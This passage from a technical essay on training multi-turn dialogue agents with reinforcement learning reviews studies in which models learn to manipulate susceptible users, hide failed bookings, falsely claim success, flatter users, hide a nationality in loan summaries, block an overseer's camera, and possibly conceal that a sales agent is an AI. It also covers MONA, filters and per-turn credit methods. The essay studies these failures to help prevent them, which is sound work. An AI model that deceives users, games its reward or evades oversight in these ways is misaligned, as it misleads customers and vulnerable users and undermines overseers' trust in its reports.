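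Another task tests whether the model learns to use an early message to set up a later gain. A user asks whether to try something risky, such as online gambling. The model's reply affects whether the user does it, and users who do it have a good time and tend to rate the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users took the risk. The simulation assumed that these users would enjoy themselves, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence that models learn schemes spanning many steps.

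### Two susceptible users in a hundred

Most people wouldn't approve of a chatbot encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users in a therapy task susceptible, meaning that they would reward bad advice if it supported what they wanted to do. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to give them harmful advice while treating everyone else properly.

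Selecting extreme conversations may help explain this. If the susceptible 2% gave the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of the positive examples.

The model could use almost any clue to tell the groups apart. In one version, it learned to do so when the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. In another, both groups started with identical messages, so the model had to identify susceptible users during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

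This is easy to miss in an average. When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently on standard tests for flattery and toxicity than it had before.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples of safe behavior into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have seen progress.

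They then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the versions they tried was reliably best. In the booking task, the filter had access to the failed call, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. The system stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

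The therapy task failed in a different way. According to the online summary of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, and eventually almost all of them, but the model kept getting worse. Among the replies that passed, slightly indulgent ones got better ratings than slightly firmer ones, and the model seems to have extrapolated from that difference. So removing the worst examples isn't enough if the ratings of the rest still favor worse behavior.

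### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and on 28 April it began rolling it back. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the problem. Because several changes were made at once, we can't tell how much the new reward contributed.

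Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. It released the new version after users in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial measured approval, so it was a poor check on a model that had become too good at winning it. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

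This episode is important evidence alongside the simulations because it involved a real product with real users. But OpenAI describes training in which the model answers a prompt and gets a score for that answer. Flattery can raise that score immediately, so the episode doesn't show a model learning to set up a later reward.

### Claims of success in 2026

More recent studies have looked for false claims like those in the booking task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A program checked whether the system had made the required changes. The system claimed success in 45% of the failures in the airline task and 48% in the retail task, or about one in ten of all conversations in those tasks. The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for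 Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result, the share was only 3%. This fits the idea that models make false claims where nobody can catch them, but Advani points out that a single domain with 15 cases can't rule out other explanations.

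Language models were poor judges of these conversations. When a judge compared two failed conversations, one that admitted failure and one that claimed success, it rated the false claim as more successful about 70% to 82% of the time, depending on the judge and the instructions. Training on such a judge's scores would reward confident endings. A simple classifier based on word patterns did much better. If a company reviewed the 10% of conversations that each method ranked as most suspicious, it would catch 72% of the false claims with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. But the classifier would probably be a bad reward too, because wording is easy to change.

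*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes how training might cause agents to overclaim. Many systems get one reward at the end of a long task, and a grader who can't check everything may prefer a convincing summary to one that admits to unfinished work. The paper didn't test this explanation, but it notes that OpenAI blamed similar grading for false claims by its model o3.

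Instructions also strongly affect how often models report failures honestly. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), six models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of their responses even though they could see that a tool had failed. For three of the models, the rate was 85% when the prompt forced a choice and close to zero when the prompt was neutral. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that one extra sentence in the prompt, naming a way to report failure, cut dishonest answers about tenfold. So at least part of the problem is that the models have no clear instruction to report a failure.

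*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a test of sycophancy over several turns, which measures how soon a model gives in when a user keeps pushing. Across 17 models, alignment training made models give in more, while larger models and those trained to reason resisted better.

False claims of success are still common, and Williams and colleagues showed that training on user ratings can produce them. But we lack a comparison of the same recent model trained with and without a reward for final approval, which could show how much of the problem comes from the reward.

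### Withholding credit for later results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a remedy for early messages that prepare a later gain: don't give them credit for it. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training credits a step with its own reward and all later ones, while MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

ordinary credit = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

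MONA credit = r_t + approval_t

Here r_t is the immediate reward for step t, and approval_t is how useful the overseer expects the step to be, judged without seeing what happened next. In the support conversation, an overseer would approve of the question about the router light because the answer narrows down the fault. The five-star rating at the end would not increase the credit for that question, and the customer's later relief would not increase the credit for the warning about a three-day repair.

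Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. Suppose easy and thorough tests both get 0.9 from the grader, and the code then scores 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, giving the easy tests 1.9 and the thorough ones 1.5. MONA gives both 0.9, so the model has no reason to make its tests easier. In the actual experiment, ordinary training led to trivial tests and bad code. MONA earned less reward, but its code did better on tests the model hadn't written.

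In the second setting, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, it described the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions.

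The third was a small grid game in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole, but can score twice by first blocking a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the released data that the agent cheated in 91.5% of games with ordinary training and in none with MONA.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried having a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and using the result as the approval. The hidden signals came back, because the summary's tone could influence the frozen copy too. This is a problem for people training dialogue models, because rerunning a conversation from the same point is also the best way to measure what a turn changed. If the model can manipulate the outcome, measuring each turn's effect more accurately also means crediting manipulation more accurately.

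### The price and the objections

MONA can't teach an agent a good strategy that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably have discouraged that move.

In SOTOPIA-RL, the role-play method discussed earlier, hiding the rest of the conversation from the judge eliminated the whole gain over imitation. This result is the closest thing to a measure of the performance lost in dialogue, though a better-informed overseer might do better than that judge.

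Overseers are also imperfect in practice, while the one in the grid game knew exactly which moves were useful. When Heath replaced it with a learned model, the best agent still didn't cheat, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath trained the agent for just 1,536 steps, though, while the original experiment used about a million, so it may have avoided cheating mostly because it had learned very little.

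A more basic objection is that MONA doesn't stop a single message from winning approval it doesn't deserve. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't solve flattery in individual replies. It wouldn't have prevented the GPT-4o problem, because that training already scored one answer at a time. MONA also removes only the incentive that training creates, so a model might still pursue a long scheme for some other reason.

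*RLHS* (2025) recommends almost the opposite. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators simulated consequences of the advice before they rate it. In three consulting tasks, this served users better than immediate ratings and kept their satisfaction high. It would also help with the failed booking, since travelers would rate the conversation differently after arriving without a ticket. Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight restores the reward for multi-step schemes, and they prefer to address flattery through better oversight.

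For current systems, I find the case for hindsight stronger.

The failures seen so far in dialogue mostly involve single messages that users can't check, and the evidence for longer schemes comes from artificial tasks. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems and suggest closer monitoring first. In the booking task, the trainer could check the airline's database and count a claimed booking as a failure if it isn't there.

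## A sales agent rewarded for conversions

A sale should be easier to check than a user's approval, because it is clear whether money changed hands. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a sales agent that learns from conversions. Most of the researchers work at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and shopping company. Their method, DuCA (Dual-Horizon Credit Assignment), combines one reward for the whole conversation with a small reward for each message.

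The conversions in training were simulated, however. The agent started as a language model trained to imitate 31,000 real sales dialogues. The researchers used another 10,000 to tune a second model to play the customer, with a profile such as "skeptical" or "price-sensitive". A language model then judged whether the customer in each finished conversation meant to buy, and that judgment counted as the conversion.

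### What the agent earns

The reward for a whole conversation, or session, is

session reward = α × conversion − β × violations

Conversion is 1 or 0, and the violations score rises when the agent uses prohibited terms or makes false promises. The weights α and β matter a lot, but Yang and colleagues don't give them. If a sale earns 10 points and a false promise loses 3, the promise increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of a sale by more than 30 percentage points.

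*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, by another Meituan team, handles a similar trade-off differently. It sets a limit of 30% on the share of conversations in which the agent gives a voucher, and during training it adjusts the penalty for vouchers according to how far the agent is from that limit. The smaller of its two models ended up giving vouchers in 30.8% of conversations. With a fixed penalty, the share was only 24.6%, but customer satisfaction was also lower, at 2.52 out of 5 compared with 2.74. A sales team could penalize false promises in the same way, with a limit close to zero.

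DuCA's reward for single messages comes from simple rules. An acceptable message earns up to 1 point, with the maximum at 30 tokens and less for anything shorter or longer. An unacceptable one gets −2. Two checks decide which it is:

- Repetition within the message, and overlap with the previous three turns, should score no more than 0.4.
- Similarity to a library of standard sales scripts should be no more than 0.85.

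The paper calls the second check "style and tone", but it only catches messages copied from the script, so a rude message could pass. The formula also accepts a message that passes *either* check, so an agent could repeat itself word for word without a penalty as long as it avoided the script. This may be a misprint, since the text describes penalties for breaking the criteria.

### Putting the two rewards on the same scale

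DuCA combines the rewards in three steps:

1. Two learned value estimates predict the session reward and the remaining message rewards from the conversation so far. Comparing these predictions with what happens gives each message a session advantage and a turn advantage.
2. Within each training batch, the program subtracts the average from each kind of advantage and divides by its standard deviation.
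3. It adds the two results with chosen weights, both 1 in the main experiments.

DuCA assigns the session reward to every turn without discounting it, so a message's session advantage is the final reward minus the reward expected just before that message. Every message still gets credit for luck and for later messages, as under the flat rule, so DuCA doesn't identify which message led to the sale. Its main addition is the separate normalization in step 2.

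Some invented numbers show why this might help. Here a conversation's result moves the session advantage by 10 points in either direction, while repetition moves the turn advantage by only 1:

| Message | Session advantage | Turn advantage | Added, then normalized | Normalized, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, sale | +10 | +1 | +1.09 | +2 |
| Repetitive, sale | +10 | −1 | +0.90 | 0 |
| Fresh, no sale | −10 | +1 | −0.90 | 0 |
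| Repetitive, no sale | −10 | −1 | −1.09 | −2 |

If the program adds the advantages before normalizing them, a repetitive message in a successful conversation gets almost as much credit as a fresh one. Fresh messages get only 0.2 more credit on average, and the much larger variation from sales can easily hide that difference. Normalizing first increases the difference to 2.

The trainer could get the same result here by making a sale worth a tenth as much. Separate normalization effectively sets new weights for every batch, which is convenient but risky. Once the agent has stopped repeating itself, for instance, the only differences left between messages might be a few tokens in length, and normalization would make those differences count as much as a sale.

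Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed separate normalization in *GDPO*, two months before DuCA. Suppose two attempts can each earn up to two points, one for each of two goals. Under GRPO, scores of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 2, namely −0.71 and +0.71. Normalizing each goal separately gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case, so meeting both goals counts for more. They also found that a model may concentrate on an easy reward even when a harder one has a larger weight, so they give the easy reward only when the model has also met the harder goal. This seems relevant to DuCA, because writing 30 tokens is much easier than making a sale.

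Adding rewards first can work when their scales are similar. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* does this with customer satisfaction and scores for each turn, and its smaller model reached a satisfaction score of 2.74, slightly above the 2.67 from GRPO. But in *One Model, Multiple Goals*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found that adding a reward for correct reasoning to one for good responses made both worse and training less stable in a sales and service system at ByteDance.

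### More sales, less repetition

Yang and colleagues tested the agents on simulated customers, with a language model as judge:

| Agent | Conversion | Compliance (out of 100) | Repetition between turns | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.23% | 59.11 | 35.87% | 11.41 |
| REINFORCE++ (adds the rewards) | 21.51% | 61.32 | 30.17% | 11.18 |
| GRPO | 22.88% | 65.40 | 15.29% | 12.49 |
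| GDPO | 22.51% | 68.53 | 17.22% | 12.19 |
| DuCA | 24.44% | 66.72 | 2.71% | 9.91 |
| DuCA, rewards added first | 24.13% | 64.09 | 1.68% | 10.31 |
| DuCA, trained on single turns | 21.64% | 60.09 | 41.75% | 12.02 |

DuCA had the highest conversion rate and repeated itself far less than GRPO. But the last two rows suggest that separate normalization isn't the main reason. Without it, the agent's conversion rate was still 1.25 points above GRPO's, compared with 1.56 points with it, and the agent repeated itself even less. Training on whole conversations mattered much more. An agent trained on single turns had a lower conversion rate than before reinforcement learning and repeated itself more.

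The repetition result is the opposite of what the invented example predicts, since adding the rewards first should have weakened the rule against repetition. The paper gives two conflicting explanations. In its theory section, it argues that the session reward outweighs the message rewards, but when discussing the results, it argues the reverse. The second explanation fits the ablation better and is quite possible, because message rewards add up. The total for ten messages can range from −20 to +10, so it could easily vary more than the single reward for a sale.

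REINFORCE++ also adds the rewards, but it did much worse than the version of DuCA that adds them. Its compliance score rose quickly at first, then collapsed after about 35 of the 70 training steps. Yang and colleagues blame the message rewards, saying the agent learned to satisfy the formatting rules and neglected everything else. They report no repeated training runs, so we can't tell whether the collapse would happen again or whether DuCA would still do better.

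They also don't say how many test conversations they used. At these conversion rates, DuCA's lead over GRPO would be twice its standard error with about 6,000 conversations per agent. The 0.31-point gain from separate normalization would need about 150,000.

DeepSeek-R1, a general model with no special training for this task, had a conversion rate of 22.85%, nearly identical to GRPO's. It repeated itself between turns only 1.01% of the time, though it was much more repetitive within a message.

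### Customers who would have bought anyway

DuCA and the earlier agent sold to the same kind of simulated customer, and the earlier agent made about 91% as many sales as DuCA. Meituan can use this comparison to see what the extra training added in the simulation, but not how many customers would have bought without a sales conversation.

Training can work without that second number, because sales that would happen whatever the agent writes cancel out on average. The number would matter more if the agent could also choose whom to call, like the publishers in Huang's model.

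The company does need the number to decide whether the calls are worthwhile. ByteDance measured it with a group of customers who received no contact. Li and colleagues report that their system achieved 89% of the human agents' total conversion rate and about 60% of the *extra* conversions the humans achieved. If the humans' rate is set at 100 and the system's at 89, the rate without contact must be about 72.5, because the system then adds 16.5, which is 60% of the 27.5 the humans add. So roughly four in five of the system's buyers would have bought without contact.

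The share was even higher in a test of an online shopping assistant. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) randomly assigned visitors on 100 websites to see the assistant, a different AI model, or no assistant. Twenty of the sites also had a group with human sales staff. Compared with no assistant, the assistant raised conversions by 8.0% (95% interval 4.1% to 11.9%), so about 100 of every 108 buyers who were offered it would have bought without it. The comparison includes people who never opened the chat. Tannenbaum founded the company that sells the assistant and doesn't claim any independent statistical review.

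### Whether simulated sales predict real ones

Yang and colleagues report no live test of DuCA. Their main evidence for the simulator is a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real conversion rates across 50 product categories and customer profiles. This is a good sign that the simulator predicts which products sell well, but it doesn't show that a change in the agent's wording would have the same effect on real customers. If a pushy sentence raised every category's simulated rate by two points and lowered every real rate by two, the correlation would stay the same.

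Three sales experts also tried to tell real customers from simulated ones. They mistook 52% of the real customers for simulations, which the paper takes as evidence that the simulations are realistic. But the paper doesn't report how the experts classified the simulated customers. Experts who were suspicious of everyone could produce the same result.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, compared simulated and real customers more directly, using 2,790 sales chats from a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which led to a payment. Chen gave a language model the start of a real conversation, had it write the customer's next message and compared that message with the real one. In one case, the real customer had written "Busy", but the model wrote "How much?" Among customers who never paid, the customer resisted the sale in 25.1% of the real messages and 13.5% of the simulated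 ones.

The difference was largest after a sales pitch, when real customers seemed to be considering the purchase 45% of the time and simulated ones 75%. An agent trained on these simulated customers would learn to pitch too often. Telling the model that customers could lose interest fixed the average but made eventual buyers too resistant.

The simulated customers mostly showed too much interest, though they did not invent purchases. Exaggerated interest is a particular problem for DuCA because its reward depends on judged intent to buy. Meituan's simulator may do better because it was tuned on real dialogues, while Chen tested only models given written instructions.

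The choice of simulator can also change which agent looks best. Tannenbaum cites a sales benchmark where models' scores with one simulated customer had a correlation of only 0.24 with their scores with another.

Other researchers use stricter checks. *IB-RL* (2026), which simulates car sales calls, counts a call as successful only if the agent gives the customer a way to take the next step and the customer confirms having taken it, so a verbal "yes" isn't enough. *TRACER* (2026) compares simulated customers with the real sessions they are based on, both one by one and in 762 groups, but it still counts a conversion when a customer leaves contact details, without requiring a payment.

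The rules for single messages need the same scrutiny, because good conversation may have little to do with sales. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, had a language model grade 60 conversations between human sellers and customers. The overall grade correlated with payment at only 0.27. The grade for finding out what the customer needed correlated at 0.37 and the grade for pacing at 0.35, but the grade for remembering earlier details had almost no correlation. These results don't establish cause, since an interested customer may have made the seller's questions look better. Still, a trainer could use results like these to choose which rules to test in an experiment.

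### Selling without being recognized as a machine

The DuCA paper reports an "identity detection rate" that fell from 10.59% before reinforcement learning to 6.11% with DuCA. The paper treats a lower rate as better and links the drop to "more professional interactions". Neither the main text nor the appendix defines the measure, but it is most likely the share of conversations in which the customer recognizes the agent as a machine.

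The other Meituan team's evaluation supports that reading. It awards points for "identity neutrality", which means not revealing that the agent is an AI, and the agent's instructions are to act purely as a human member of staff.

A reward for conversions could encourage an agent to hide that it's a chatbot, even though DuCA's reward doesn't include the detection rate. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment in which telling customers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. If an agent sells to 20% of customers who don't know and 4% of those who do, it gets five times as many conversions by hiding the fact. Training would then favor evasive answers to "are you a robot?" even if nobody had asked for them. But an agent can also lower the detection rate harmlessly, by repeating itself less.

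Adding the detection rate to the reward would make this worse, because it would reward the agent for deceiving customers even when the deception didn't lead to a sale. Customers have a reason to want to know whether they're talking to a machine, since they may judge a recommendation differently if it comes from one that learned to sell. Some places also have laws on disclosure. Tannenbaum points to California's bot disclosure law and the EU AI Act, whose transparency rules for such systems apply from August 2026. *FEND* (2026), which studies how AI callers can tell who or what has answered the phone, argues that being able to detect a machine is no substitute for disclosure.

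Disclosing that a sales agent is an AI doesn't have to ruin sales. Tannenbaum's assistant introduced itself as an AI, and 11.26% of the people who chatted with it converted, compared with 11.20% for human staff on the same sites. Those people had chosen to chat, though, so the result may not apply to unexpected sales calls. The assistant's disclosure was part of a fixed greeting, which is sensible in training too, because the policy can't learn to leave out a line it doesn't write. The trainer can also count any later denial by the agent that it is an AI as a violation.

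## Estimating what each turn changed

DuCA can reward a conversation that went better than expected, but it can't identify which message caused the improvement. Two other methods can better estimate each message's effect. A trainer can estimate the chance of success before every turn and credit each turn with the change in that estimate, much as RUDDER does. Or the trainer can go back to a turn, send a different message and compare how the conversations end.

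### Changes in the chance of success

Suppose a support conversation has four turns and ends in success, which counts as 1. A critic estimates the chance of success before each turn:

| Turn | Chance before it | Chance after the customer's reply | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.70 | +0.35 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1 (actual result) | +0.32 |

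The credits add up to 0.70, the outcome minus the starting chance, because the estimates in between cancel out, as in potential-based shaping. If the customer was certain from the start to be satisfied, the chance begins and ends at 1, so the credits add up to 0. Last-click attribution would have given the final turn full credit.

The last turn's 0.32 partly reflects luck. If the estimate of 0.68 is right, 68 of 100 such conversations succeed and 32 fail. The last turn gets +0.32 in each success and −0.68 in each failure, which averages to zero if the message makes no difference. The 0.32 in one conversation therefore can't be read as the effect of that message. As with RUDDER, the other turns also get credit for whatever the customer happened to reply.

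Errors in the critic are a bigger problem. Suppose the true chance before turn 3 was 0.50. Then turn 2 should have received 0.15 instead of 0.35, and turn 3 should have received 0.18 instead of −0.02. The total is still 0.70, so checking it can't reveal the mistake, as with return decomposition.

Many trainers reduce their dependence on the critic with generalized advantage estimation, which adds a fraction λ of the next turn's credit to each turn's own:

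credit_t = change_t + λ × credit_(t+1)

| λ | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

With λ at 1, each turn's credit is the actual outcome minus the estimated chance of success just before that turn. DuCA treats its session reward this way. Errors in later estimates then no longer affect a turn's credit, but each turn again gets credit for everything that happened after it.

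### Ten possible replies at a crisis line

*Hanging in the Balance* (Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) applied this idea to 1,000 chats between human counselors and people in crisis at Crisis Text Line, a US counseling service. In half of the chats the person in crisis stopped answering, and in the other half they later rated the counselor as helpful. A model correctly predicted which would happen 73% of the time.

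Before each counselor's reply, a language model wrote ten possible replies, and the forecasting model estimated the chance of losing the person after each one. If the ten estimates varied widely, the moment counted as pivotal. Counselors took an average of 102 seconds to answer in the most pivotal tenth of moments and 94.5 seconds in the least pivotal tenth, so they may have noticed that more was at stake.

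In chats that ended well, the forecast also improved most after the counselor's reply at pivotal moments. This pattern could arise even if the replies had no effect. Suppose the chance of a good ending is 50%, and the person's next message will move it to either 90% or 10%, whatever the counselor writes. Among chats that end well, nine in ten will have moved to 90%, so the forecast will have risen by 32 points on average. Larger swings would produce a larger average rise. Nguyen and colleagues accept that they haven't established a causal link and call for controlled experiments.

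### Going back and sending something else

Re-running a conversation from a fixed turn, with a simulated user, is the closest thing in dialogue training to an advertiser's holdout test.

The cost depends on how many turns the trainer varies at once. With four possible replies at each of ten turns, the options are:

| Design | Finished conversations | System messages |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree: every combination of replies | 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 | 1,398,100 |
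| Single branches: four replies at each turn of one conversation | 4 × 10 = 40 | 220 |
| Single branches that stop after two more turns | 40, mostly unfinished | 108 |

Running one continuation per reply gives a very noisy estimate of the difference between two replies. If half of all conversations succeed, that estimate has a standard error of 71 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points takes 50 continuations of each reply. Studying the turns of a single conversation this way takes 2,000 conversations and 11,000 messages.

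*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used single branches with a short look-ahead to train an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini played the user, who wanted help with a document, some code or a maths problem. Each reply's reward was the average quality of the conversations that followed it, including task success, length and how engaging a judge found them. On the document task, looking ahead worked better than scoring only the immediate reply.

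The trained model solved 16.5% of the maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the original model when it was told to ask more questions. In a test with 201 people writing documents, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Wu and colleagues connect their reward to estimating causal effects, which is fair within the simulation because the replies start from the same conversation. The test with people evaluated the finished model, so it can't show whether any particular reply got the right credit.

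Another way to save money is to branch only at turns that are likely to affect what happens later. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) does this when testing agents, since greetings and identity checks rarely do. It uses a language model to choose where to try different user messages. A trainer could instead branch at pivotal moments like those identified in the crisis line conversations, but would miss any important turn that the forecasting model did not flag as pivotal.

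*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces one earlier assistant message with neutral text and replays the rest of the conversation. The test covered 237 conversations in which the assistant's performance had clearly dropped, and produced 1,440 usable branches. Some of these conversations went badly by chance, so almost any change could make them look better on a second attempt, which makes the results harder to interpret. Replacing the same message with a harmless paraphrase would show how much of the improvement was due to chance.

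### MICA's distance to a supported state

In emotional support, a message may upset someone briefly but help several turns later. *MICA* doesn't use full trees, because they take too much compute. It also doesn't compare replies across conversations that have reached the same state, because two conversations differ from the first reply onward. It doesn't use a critic either, because a critic's errors can build up in long conversations.

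MICA uses a judge model to track three of the simulated user's needs: to be understood, to be comforted and to be helped forward. These needs are the coordinates of a point, and the point's distance from zero measures how much support the user still needs. A message's immediate reward is the amount by which it reduces that distance.

Suppose the distance starts at 10 and goes to 9, 5, 6 and 2. The four messages get immediate rewards of 1, 4, −1 and 4. Adding up the rewards from each message onward gives 8, 7, 3 and 4 (the actual method discounts later rewards slightly). MICA compares each total with the totals at the same turn in other conversations from the same scenario. It also compares each immediate reward with those from all turns in the group, then averages the two results. The third message can therefore get positive credit even though it increased the distance, if the recovery afterwards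 was unusually good.

This measures what happened after a message but, unlike a holdout test, not what would have happened without it. Some people calm down after venting, whatever anyone writes. Comparing conversations at the same turn removes this general trend, but the users may still be in different situations. A user who is still very upset at turn five has more room to improve than one who is already calm, so earlier mistakes that left the user upset can raise the later totals. Such differences average out in training but add noise.

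The experiments used four conversations per scenario and three training runs for each method. All the methods had the same number of conversations and the same per-turn scores from the judge. These are the results on EMPA, a benchmark for emotional support:

| Model | Before training | GRPO with the scores added up | Immediate rewards only | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
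| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

GRPO received the judge's scores as one total per conversation, so MICA's lead comes from keeping the turns separate and from how it scales the scores, not from having more information. Combining the long-run part with the immediate rewards added another 5 to 8 points.

Replacing the judge changed the average EMPA score by at most 2.7 points, so the method doesn't depend on one particular judge. But the judges could still share a mistake, as other model judges can. Gains were much smaller on tests of single replies. The 7-billion-parameter model, for instance, rose only from 54.5 to 55.8 on EQ-Bench. *MICA* says its main limitation is that it needs detailed feedback after every turn, which real users seldom provide.

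### EIBench's changing moods

*EIBench* gets that feedback from the simulated user. After each reply, the simulator updates two numbers between 0 and 100, one for the user's negative emotion and one for the user's relationship with the assistant. The benchmark has 2,009 training scenarios and 213 test scenarios, in which the assistant has to comfort someone, hold a boundary under pressure, repair its own mistake or build rapport. The final score depends on how far the two numbers have moved toward a realistic good ending or a bad one.

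For credit, the training method starts with the usual GRPO advantage for the conversation, then adjusts it for each turn:

turn credit = conversation advantage + 15 × (turn score − average turn score)

The turn score is the average of the drop in negative emotion and the rise in the relationship, each divided by 100. Suppose a conversation has an advantage of 1, and its three turns score 0.10, −0.05 and 0.04, which average 0.03. In this example, each turn's credit is 1 plus 15 times the difference between its score and that average, which gives 2.05, −0.20 and 1.15. The credits still average 1, so the turn scores move credit between turns without changing the conversation's average.

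That centering mattered a lot for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Average test score |
|---|---|
| None | −22.4 |
| Final outcome only | −4.9 |
| Outcome plus uncentered turn scores | +10.0 |
| Outcome plus centered turn scores | +22.4 |

The best of 15 existing models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored +23.0. When a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, played the user, the trained model's score fell to +16.6, still 40 points above its starting score. So most of the improvement carried over, but some was specific to the simulator used in training.

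Unlike MICA, this method gives a turn extra credit only for the immediate change in mood. A necessary question that upsets the user would lose credit compared with the other turns, and only the outcome of the whole conversation could make up for it. The score also measures only the user's mood and trust. In the boundary scenarios, the assistant should hold firm, but whether giving in lowers its score depends on how the simulated user reacts.

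The simulators favored their own models. Qwen3-Max ranked third of the 15 in its own simulation and eleventh in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second in its own and tenth in Qwen3-Max's. A ranking based on more than 4,000 human comparisons of the models had a correlation of 0.82 with one simulator's ranking and 0.70 with the other's. These correlations reasonably support the benchmark as a ranking of models, but they don't establish whether the mood really changed at the turn where the simulator recorded the change.

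### Denser feedback or truer credit

A method that scores every turn may work better because the scores are accurate, or because more frequent feedback makes training easier. Shuffling the scores among the turns of each conversation could separate these explanations, because it would keep the amount of feedback the same but assign credit to the wrong turns.

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close to such a test. Its method, MT-GRPO (multi-turn GRPO), samples several actions from the same point and compares their immediate rewards. It then adds the advantages of later turns to those of earlier ones. The agent in the paper had two turns, a Wikipedia search and an answer, so the search gets credit for its own results and for the answer, while the answer gets credit only for itself.

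GRPO trained on the sum of the search and answer rewards reached 33.5% correct answers, while MT-GRPO reached 50.1%. Both received the same kinds of reward, so this gain is evidence that dividing credit between turns helps. Part of the gain may come from MT-GRPO scaling the two rewards separately. With only the answer reward, GRPO made no successful searches and got no answers right.

Two turns are also the only case in which the method needs no more conversations than GRPO. With four samples and ten turns, it would need 4⁹ (262,144) conversations, all of the same length.

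Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, avoided that cost by comparing turn five of one conversation with turn five of another, even though the situations differ. They trained agents to handle simulated airline customers. These are the results for the larger of their two models:

| Training | Success rate |
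|---|---|
| None | 58.0% |
| MT-GRPO, outcome only | 68.0% |
| MT-GRPO, intuitive turn rewards | 54.0% |
| MT-GRPO, calibrated turn rewards | 69.5% |

The intuitive rewards gave 0.3 points for looking up information, but lookups were equally common in successes and failures. The calibrated version bases the reward for each kind of action on how strongly it correlates with success, so lookups get zero. This could undervalue a lookup that every conversation needs, just as the advantage is zero for a greeting the system always sends.

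Feedback after every turn therefore doesn't guarantee better results. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the gap between 68% and 54% to a lower learning rate. Calibration beat outcome-only training by 1.5 points, or three of the 200 test conversations.

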